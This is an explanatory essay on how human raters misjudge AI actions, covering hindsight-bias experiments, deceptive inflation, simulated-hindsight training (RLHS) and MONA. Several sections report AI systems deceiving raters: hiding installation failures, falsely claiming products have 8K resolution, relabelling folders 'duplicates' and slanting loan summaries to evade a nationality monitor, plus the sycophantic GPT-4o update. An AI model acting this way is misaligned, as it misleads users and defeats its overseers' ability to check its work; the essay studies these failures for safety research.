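The students listened to half an hour of testimony about a drawbridge that could trap ice and debris in winter and cause a flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year, by the same arithmetic that makes deleting backups worthwhile below 2%.

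In one group, acting as a planning committee, 6 of 25 people (24%) decided to hire the operator. In a second group, acting as jurors after a flood, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city responsible for not having hired one. They also tended to give higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood.

The judge warned a third group about hindsight and told them to think about how events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 14 of 25 (56%) still held the city responsible. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that more successful corrections had required people to state reasons for other outcomes, whereas these jurors could ignore the advice. A reminder at the top of a rating form may be just as easy to ignore.

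Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in this invented case. The jurors may have been too harsh, or the committee too complacent, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The settings also differed, since a trial draws more attention to blame than a planning meeting does. Still, the two groups applied the same rule to nearly the same evidence and reached different conclusions. An agent that learned from the committee's approvals would often look negligent to the jury.

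Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the problem. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) in which 84 German judges read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew what harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

However, knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the question was whether *some* harm had been foreseeable. The researchers suspect that the two groups understood this question differently, because the judges who knew the outcome could think of the harm that had occurred, while the others had to guess which harm was meant. A designer could test both wordings, but shouldn't rely on the vaguer one to remove the bias.

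Oeberst and Goeckenjan also argue that hindsight bias comes from working hard to explain an event. People look for causes that fit what happened and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way. On this view, more time will not help raters unless they use it to consider other outcomes.

### How a bad outcome leads to blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń used ten experiments with 2,043 participants to study the steps by which an outcome leads to a harsh judgment. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides a flood is unlikely this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and two children.

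People who read the bad ending thought that the flood had been more likely and that the farmer had less reason to expect a dry year. They also considered her more negligent, meaning that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and assigned her more blame and punishment. A statistical analysis suggested that the outcome raised the perceived probability of a flood, which made the farmer seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the analysis accounted for those steps, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. However, about two-thirds of its effect on punishment did not pass through probability or negligence.

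To find out whether people would endorse these judgments on reflection, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 others both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About four in five rated a flood practically equally likely for both farmers, and a similar share considered them equally negligent, but only 49% gave them equal punishment. Most people seem to think luck should not affect judgments of negligence, but many think it can affect punishment. A rater asked whether an agent "should be penalised" may deliberately take the outcome into account.

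The researchers then tried three corrections. The table shows how far apart the ratings were after the bad and neutral endings, in standard deviations.

| What participants did | Likelihood of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending, with no correction | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the likelihood before learning the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
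| Read both endings, then learned which had occurred | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance had been 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Across this story and a second one about a speeding driver, estimating the likelihood in advance did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence, blame or the perceived likelihood of harm. The other two corrections reduced the effect on all four judgments. With the expert's figure, the differences in perceived likelihood and negligence were no longer significant.

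Reading both endings worked much better than the judge's instruction in the drawbridge experiment, probably because participants had a specific alternative in front of them and didn't have to invent one. For the backups, the form could describe two outcomes of the deletion, one where nobody needs a file and one where somebody does, before revealing which happened.

The expert's figure is even easier to adapt if the developer has records, because the developer can put the past loss rate on the form before the outcome, as with raters making a forecast. But more than half of the participants who read the expert's statement still put the chance above 5%, so the rate should be displayed prominently.

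Stating the odds is also only a partial remedy. Everyone in the heart operation study knew about the 8% risk, yet the outcome still had a large effect on their ratings. That study had no group without the figure, so it can't show how much worse the bias would be without it. In the flood story, some of the outcome's effect on blame remained even when people agreed about the likelihood. This remainder is closer to pure outcome bias, and better probabilities wouldn't correct it.

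### When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

Raters who change their minds after a loss are not always making a mistake. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that outcomes often give people useful information about how careful someone was.

In one study's second experiment, 241 participants judged a man who hears noises in his house while his family is away and goes to confront the intruder. In one version of the story, he harmlessly disturbs a burglar. In the other, he accidentally causes the death of a family friend. When he carried a gun or a bat, participants considered him more negligent if the friend died. When he was unarmed and merely called out, the outcome did not affect how negligent they considered him or how much blame and punishment they gave him.

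Nobes and colleagues suggest that learning about the friend made people realise that the man should have found out who was there before arming himself. People had much less to learn from the outcome when the man took no weapon. They explain the flood experiments the same way. Everyone who reads both endings has the same information, so their judgments should become more similar. The existing experiments can't fully separate this kind of learning from hindsight bias.

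Probability theory does show how much a rater should learn from a loss. Suppose a rater doesn't know whether an agent checked that nobody needed the backups, and considers both possibilities equally likely. The chance of a loss is 1% without the check and 0.2% with it. By Bayes' rule, after a loss

$$\frac{P(\text{no check} \mid \text{loss})}{P(\text{check} \mid \text{loss})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.01}{0.002} = 5$$

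The rater should now be 83% sure that the agent skipped the check. Deletion is worth +0.5 without the check and +0.9 with it, so the score for the decision should fall from 0.70 to about 0.57. This drop is legitimate but tiny compared with the drop to −49 that a rater would make by scoring the loss itself. If nobody needs a file, the score should barely change, because that result was almost certain whether or not the agent checked.

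A loss can also show that a type of action is riskier than anyone thought. How much it should change the estimated risk depends on the existing record. If 10 of the last 1,000 deletions led to a loss, one more raises the rate from 1% to 1.1%, and deletion is still worthwhile. If the record is 1 loss in 100 deletions, one more raises the rate to almost 2%, the point at which deletion stops being worthwhile. When an agent does something for the first time, a single bad result may deserve a lot of weight.

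Sometimes the outcome reveals a danger that the rater had overlooked, and the rater is then right to lower the score. Whether the agent deserves criticism depends on whether it could have discovered the danger with the information it had.

A bad outcome is therefore good evidence of a bad decision when the rater knows little about the agent's conduct or the risk, and when careless decisions lead to that outcome much more often than careful ones. It is poor evidence when the rater can see what the agent checked from its log and can estimate the odds from a long record. Direct evidence of carelessness counts even when the outcome is good. If the PocketOS agent did guess instead of verifying, its decision would have deserved a low score even if the company had got all its data back.

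### Whether people judge machines more by results

The physicians, farmers and city officials in these experiments were all human. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues described the same events to different groups of participants, with either a person or a machine responsible. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

If raters do the same with AI agents, experiments about human decisions will underestimate how much outcomes influence their scores. The argument by Nobes and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Raters can easily imagine why a person acted but may have little idea how a machine reached its decision, so they rely mainly on the result to judge the decision's quality. If so, showing raters what the agent knew and checked should reduce the difference between how they judge AI agents and people.

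The effect may also depend on what the machine did. Meder and colleagues (2019) studied how people judged automated cars that could brake in their lane or swerve, when either choice might lead to a collision. People tended to see staying in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. A collision affected their judgments of staying in the lane less than their judgments of swerving. Similarly, raters might more readily forgive an agent that leaves files alone and runs out of space than one that deletes files and loses something important.

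Those studies used short descriptions of machines, and raters of a real agent may have much more information. A developer could test whether raters judge a real agent more by its results than they judge a person by giving four groups of raters the same log of a file deletion. The developer would tell two groups that an employee deleted the files and the other two that an AI agent did. Within each pair, one group would read that nobody needed the files and the other that somebody did. If the scores for the agent differ more between good and bad outcomes than the scores for the employee do, the raters are judging the agent more by its results.

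## What training does to raters' mistaken predictions, and simulated outcomes as a remedy

Raters' mistakes make the assessment of a finished system wrong, but when a developer trains a system on the ratings, the mistakes also change the system. If some outputs make raters too optimistic, training makes those outputs more common. The average error then grows even though the raters are no worse at predicting than before.

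Suppose an output y has the true value V(y), and e(y) is the raters' error about it. Training searches for outputs with a high

$$\text{score}(y) = V(y) + e(y)$$

An error that is the same for every output does no harm in training, because the best output still gets the highest score. If the error varies, training favours the outputs that raters overestimate. An output can also cause the error by shaping the rater's beliefs. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimises for it.

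In an invented version of the backups example, the agent can do one of four things:

| What the agent does | What it reports | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without checking | "Nobody has checked these files" | +0.5 | −1 |
| Checks, then deletes | "I checked these files" | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Deletes without checking | "I checked these files" | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Deletes without checking | "These are obsolete duplicates" | +0.5 | +1 |

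The admission in the first row leads the rater to estimate a 4% chance of a loss, while the word "duplicates" in the last row makes the rater overlook the loss. If the untrained agent takes all four actions equally often, the average score is 0.45 and the average true value is 0.6, so a pilot study before training would find the raters slightly too pessimistic. Training then moves the agent to the action in the last row, which has a score of 1 but a true value of 0.5, so the trained agent gets its high score from the raters' optimism.

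The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. Wording that raises expectations gets higher scores, so it becomes more frequent.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters have to guess about past events they didn't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) used deliberately simple examples to work out what training does in that situation.

In one of them, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The rater sees only a log of messages. If the CUDA installation fails, the failure appears in the log unless the agent has suppressed error messages. A log that shows only the driver could therefore mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

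The driver is worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6 in the version the researchers simulated. A rater who sees the silent log and puts the chance of a hidden failure at h values the outcome at 1 − 6h. The table shows each policy's average true value and average apparent value. For the trusting rater, h is 50% and CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time; for the suspicious rater, the figures are 90% and 10%.

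| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (trusting rater) | Apparent value (trusting rater) | True value (suspicious rater) | Apparent value (suspicious rater) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | +1 | −2 | +1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any failure | +3.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | +3 | +4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training maximises the apparent value, so with the trusting rater it produces an agent that hides its failures, even though showing them would be better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that a policy looks better to raters than the reference policy does and that raters overestimate it by more. In this example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

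With the suspicious rater, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks terrible to the rater, who assumes a hidden failure. Training instead produces an agent that tries an installation that fails nine times out of ten, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices true value to reduce raters' underestimates. Here the agent removes an underestimate of 5.4 but loses 3.5 in true value. In a milder example, an agent prints long logs because the rater distrusts silence, even though the rater doesn't want to read them.

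Lang and colleagues prove that if training yields a policy that looks best but isn't, the policy must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Telling raters to be more suspicious is therefore a poor general remedy. It would work in the first case, because hiding no longer gives an advantage once h is above five-sixths, but in the second case suspicion causes the damage.

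Keeping raters informed about the current agent would help more. The trusting rater's 50% estimate may have been accurate for the untrained agent, but after training every silent log comes from a failed run. A rater who knew this would value the hiding policy at 3, its true value, and prefer the open one at 3.5. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, apparent value equals true value if raters know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly about it. Few raters could meet that standard, but the result supports Dandekar and colleagues' suggestion to regularly show raters how the agent behaves now.

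### Correcting scores with a model of the rater's beliefs

A developer who knows what the rater believed can try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases by giving the learning algorithm the exact beliefs of an artificial rater. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the best policy in three.

The correction failed for the trusting rater. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so we can't tell from the rater's choices whether they value the two successes equally. Many sets of values fit the same choices, and some of them reward suppression. The same ambiguity existed in one of the three cases where the correction succeeded, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

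Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed a more realistic version of the idea. They assume that people think in features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, and doubt that people imagine complete sequences of events with a probability for each. In an early experiment at OpenAI, raters watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded hovering. A developer who knew about the mistake could credit the reward to grasping, which is what the raters thought they were rewarding.

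In the model, R is how much the rater values a feature, ε is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and λ is how strongly it is actually present. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

A developer who knows ε and λ can work out R from the scores, then use it to calculate the true values.

One of their examples concerns code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater gives working code a score of 3 and misses a vulnerability in it. From this score alone, the developer can't tell how much the rater cares about vulnerabilities, or even whether they like or dislike them. If the rater also gives −7 to similar code in which they do notice a vulnerability, the developer can infer that a vulnerability lowers the rater's score by 10. The code with the missed vulnerability should then have a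 value of −7 instead of 3. This works even if the rater keeps missing some vulnerabilities, as long as they recognise others and the developer knows which ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the backups. Suppose a rater scores the deletion at −1 and says separately that the chance of a loss is 4%. Freeing the space is worth 1, so if L is how bad the rater considers a loss, then 1 − 0.04L = −1 and L is 50. Replacing the rater's 4% with the recorded rate of 1% gives the correct score of +0.5. This works only if the rater used the 4% when choosing the score, which a designer can't take for granted. If the rater scored the deletion low out of general unease and made up a probability afterwards, the calculated L would be misleading.

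Researchers usually can't know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the rater's actual beliefs allow, and if the scores then leave only one possible answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. A second version of that AI model, adapted to miss what the rater would miss, would stand in for the rater's beliefs. They call the adaptation the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

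### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

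The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of judgment used in training, so it was unlikely to expose an error in that judgment.

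This is real-world evidence that optimising for immediate approval can spoil a product that people say they like. It is weaker evidence about mistaken predictions, since some users may have approved of flattery because they enjoyed it, without expecting any consequence. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI has not reported an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

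In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction takes a long time to measure, and if an action is harmful, someone has to suffer the harm before it can be measured.

### How simulated hindsight removes an incentive to mislead

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences instead of waiting for them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a world model (one that predicts what will happen) to generate a plausible outcome, which the rater sees before giving a score.

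The foresight value, defined at the start, rests on the rater's own belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces that belief with the world model's belief, w:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[\,EU(s)\,]$$

A shopping chatbot's answer can change the foresight value by affecting what the customer buys or what the customer believes about the purchase. If the world model isn't given the answer, the hindsight value reflects only the effect on what the customer buys. A false claim can then raise the score only by leading the customer to a better purchase, which false claims seldom do. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes, because the customer's beliefs don't enter the score and the chatbot isn't rewarded for distorting them.

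Their main experiments use a shop where the customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot can see product details that the customer can't. They calculate the customer's true utility as follows:

- buying nothing gives 0;
- buying a product that fails the requirement gives −1;
- buying a product that meets the requirement gives the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

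In one of their conversations, the customer can choose between three televisions.

| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told its customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight recommended C. Both customers expected to get the cheapest television that met their requirement, an outcome with a utility of 1, so a rater judging by expected utility would have no reason to prefer either conversation. If B lacks 8K, the true utilities are −1 for the first customer and 1 for the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who knew these outcomes would choose the honest chatbot 88% of the time.

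The incentive to mislead is stronger when no product is suitable. An honest chatbot then leads the customer to buy nothing, for a utility of 0, while a chatbot that invents an 8K screen leads the customer to expect a utility of 1. With foresight labels, the false claim would win 73% of comparisons against the honest answer. With hindsight labels, which reflect the customer's actual utility of −1, it would win only 27%. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback showed this behaviour too, claiming that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

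### The training procedure and its results

The training data came from simulated shopping trips with language models in every role:

1. A language model playing the customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer model decides what to buy, if anything.
3. For hindsight labels, the world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. For foresight labels, this step is missing.
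4. The customer model says which shop gave the better service.
5. A learning algorithm trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and served as the world model. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only some of the outcome, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they learn everything about the outcome. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where people rarely find out about the products they didn't buy.

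The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in simulated shopping, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, while DPO adjusts it directly from the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
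| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced advice that raters scored almost perfectly but that left customers worse off than buying nothing. As training continued, ratings rose and true utility fell, as one would expect if optimisation were increasing the raters' error. Partial hindsight made true utility positive, but at 0.18 it was still far below the maximum of 1. Results were similar for simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

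The effects also reached unrelated tasks. Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping and then tested on TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark. Its average accuracy on the questions about made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its score on a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, changed little, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and to 0.667 with hindsight.

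### What happened with human customers

All of those scores came from a language model. To see how people would respond, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each of them one of 10 shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants had a fixed requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate. (This has nothing to do with the regret of a segment.)

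| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's did not change. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the second chatbot, so better training also made the immediate rating more informative.

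This is direct evidence about people rating an AI. The same participants gave much lower scores after the outcome than before it, so their first scores tended to be too optimistic. But the chatbot's false statements caused that error, so the study doesn't show that people are optimistic about AI actions in general. Participants also didn't spend their own money, and the researchers had told them what they needed.

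The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treated the 200 participants as independent even though each saw one of only 10 scenarios, with chatbot answers generated in advance. Another set of scenarios could give noticeably different averages. The direction of the differences is unlikely to change, though, because they are large, at about 0.8 standard deviations for both true utility and the later rating.

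A separate study tested whether the language model was a fair substitute for human raters in training. In each of 10 scenarios, 30 people compared two shops, and the researchers took the majority's choice. The language model agreed with the majority every time, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only 10 scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 70%. Agreement with the majority also doesn't show that the model could predict an individual customer's choice, since some people may have chosen differently.

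### What the customer never finds out

People who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they never learned what they had missed, so their second rating couldn't reflect it.

Partial hindsight has the same gap during training. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, by the researchers' rule, but the outcome shown to the customer was entirely good because the racks were adjustable.

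Partial hindsight therefore discourages false claims about the product the customer buys, but does little to discourage silence about a better one. A shop that earns more from expensive products would have a commercial reason to leave this problem unfixed. Oracle hindsight would fix it. In the backup example, the equivalent would be to show the rater both what happened after the agent deleted the files and what would have happened if it had kept them.

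### What the theorem covers

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as raters see further into the future. The proof assumes that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards stay within fixed limits, and that the discount factor γ is below 1. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, what they haven't seen can change the difference in value between two options by at most

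$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps, the limit is about 0.09, which is negligible. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 raises the limit to about 120, which guarantees almost nothing. So the theorem is reassuring only if harm shows up quickly or late harm counts for little.

The formula also has no term for simulation errors, and the theorem assumes that raters correctly value whatever they see. The claim that an imperfect world model is good enough rests on the separate argument about incentives and on experiments in which the customer makes a single purchase and immediately learns how it turned out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulation.

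The shopping tasks also leave out luck. The chatbot can often look up whether a television has 8K resolution, so a bad outcome usually means bad advice. In tasks where good decisions sometimes turn out badly, simulated outcomes could introduce the same outcome bias as real ones.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 for immediate feedback.

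The method may have tolerated the change because the simulator's random mistakes make comparisons noisier without reversing the average ranking. Suppose the simulator correctly reports whether a product is suitable with probability q. A customer who buys an unsuitable product at the best price then has an average simulated utility of 1 − 2q, compared with 0 for one who buys nothing. Honest advice to buy nothing therefore scores higher on average whenever q is above 50%.

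That tolerance depends on gains and losses being of similar size. In the backup example, the loss is 50 times as large as the gain. If a simulator produces the loss in 4% of runs instead of the true 1%, it is wrong in only three runs in a hundred, but the average score falls from +0.5 to −1. A simulator that never produces the loss gives every deletion +1, including reckless ones. Simulated hindsight can therefore replace the raters' shared error with the simulator's own.

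Even an accurate simulator can mislead raters if each one sees only one outcome. If a deletion has a 1% chance of causing a loss, about 99 out of 100 raters would see a harmless deletion. Showing each rater a large batch of simulated outcomes, or the share that ended in a loss, would convey the risk better.

If the simulator is independent of the AI's answer, the AI can't raise its score by misleading the rater about an action, but it can still do so by choosing actions whose results the simulator predicts too favorably. If the simulator wrongly gives every cloud folder a spare copy, deleting cloud folders will score well, and training will make the AI do it more often. The simulator's error then replaces e(y) in the formula for the score. The chatbots had little opportunity for this in the shopping experiments, because the only question was whether a product had a listed feature.

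### When the AI can influence the simulator

The argument about incentives fails if the world model's input includes what the chatbot said. A language model used as the world model may then repeat the chatbot's claim about 8K resolution as the outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. This is easy in a shop, where a table of product features determines the outcome. If the chatbot's model also serves as the world model, the developer should also use a frozen copy for the simulation, so that training the chatbot can't change the world model.

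In RLHS, the rater judges the conversation and the outcome together, so charm or flattery can still raise the score even when the outcome is mediocre.

Agents that act on computers are harder to isolate from the simulator, because it has to read an agent's command to predict what the command will do. A developer can withhold the agent's explanation, but the agent may also have written comments in the code, chosen the file names or edited the documents that the simulator consults. If the agent has renamed a folder "duplicates", that could lower the simulator's estimate of the chance of a loss, just as the word lowered the rater's.

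A developer can test for this by running the simulator on the same deletion several times, changing only the agent's explanation, comments and file names. The same files are deleted each time, so the predicted rate of loss should not change. If reassuring words lower it, training against that simulator will teach the agent to use them.

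## Choosing when to collect the score and what to ask

A designer can ask for a score before the outcome, after it, or at both times. A score given before the outcome (a foresight label) includes the rater's mistaken predictions, while one given afterward (a hindsight label) includes the effects of luck and any result the agent has faked. The better choice depends on which problem distorts the scores more for the kind of action being rated. The wording of the question also matters, because a rater may answer "Did this step help?" and "Will this task succeed?" quite differently for the same run.

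### Scoring steps instead of results

Much of the evidence for scoring early comes from mathematics. A developer can reward a solution if its final answer is right (outcome supervision) or have a rater judge each step (process supervision).

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one language model on worked solutions written by people and another only on whether its final answers were right. The two models got a similar share of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But when the answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 11.4% of the time and the second's 19.8%, a difference that raters would have missed if they had graded only the answers. These last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

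Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at a problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results when the researchers used identical solutions and had a large AI model do the labelling. They attribute the advantage to step labels showing where a solution went wrong, which a wrong final answer doesn't show.

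These were not pure foresight labels, though, because Lightman's labelers knew the correct final answer and Uesato's annotators had a full reference solution. A step in algebra is also right or wrong as soon as it is written, while it is less clear whether an agent was right to delete a folder. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers of such agents have to estimate the quality of single actions from how the run turns out. Step labels also take a lot of work. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls them the gold standard for finding the faulty step, but points out that an expert may have to evaluate every step of every run.

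Uesato and colleagues give another reason to score actions one at a time. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users score each action separately, a later change in their tastes does not raise the score of the action that caused it.

### How MONA uses the rater's forecast

That protection disappears if training adds the scores together. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the rewards that come later, so an early step can be rewarded for making a later one look better than it is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), makes training myopic, or short-sighted, by giving each action only its own score. The rater provides the foresight by judging how useful the action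 will be for the rest of the task.

Let r be the immediate reward at each step, γ the discount factor and A the rater's approval. For the action at step t, the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \sum_{k>t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

The approval is a foresight label, so it must not depend on what happened after the action. Otherwise, the later rewards would re-enter the score through it.

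Suppose the true chance of needing a file in a certain folder is 4%, which makes deleting the folder worth −1, and a rater would score it correctly. But if the agent first renames the folder "duplicates", the rater overlooks the loss and scores the deletion at +1. The rater scores the renaming itself at −0.1 because it is pointless. Ordinary training without discounting adds these up to +0.9, which beats the 0 for leaving the folder alone, so the agent learns to rename and delete. Under MONA, the renaming earns only its own −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent doesn't learn the trick even though the rater never notices it.

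MONA will still teach the agent to rename folders if the rater finds the renaming tidy and gives it +0.1. It also does nothing about a single action that fools the rater, so an agent that comes across a folder already called "duplicates" will still delete it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on invented loan applications. A language model first summarised each application, and a second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary, earning +1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one. The researchers had designed the data so that cash flow indicated the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

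With ordinary training, the agent earned more than 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. The rigged data marked English applicants for rejection, and the agent had learned to write more negative summaries for them than for otherwise identical Welsh applicants. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. An agent trained with MONA on the same scores earned about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. An AI model did the monitoring, so the experiment tests the training method, not people's ability to give good approval scores.

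### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the rater doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA produces the best possible agent if each action's approval score equals its true future value when followed by the best possible behaviour. If the scores instead reflect how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume accurate scores, so they don't cover raters whose forecasts are biased.

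Training with MONA does not correct raters' biases. If raters overestimate the chance of a loss and mark down a worthwhile deletion, the agent will learn never to delete. A thousand harmless deletions would not change this unless someone showed the raters the record. An agent trained on real outcomes would eventually learn that deleting is worthwhile. MONA is therefore a good choice only when agents gaming outcomes is a bigger danger than raters making bad forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend closer monitoring first.

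They also rank ways of producing the approval score by how much it depends on outcomes. One of the safest is for the rater to predict how useful the action will be without seeing what the agent does next. Showing the rater a simulation of the agent finishing the task gives up most of the protection, and using the real result is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, they tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality affected the frozen copy's decision without being stated.

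This warning applies to simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues proposed for chatbots that mislead customers. Simulated hindsight may reward plans spread over several steps, which MONA blocks. But of the two methods, only simulated hindsight corrects a rater's false belief about a single piece of advice.

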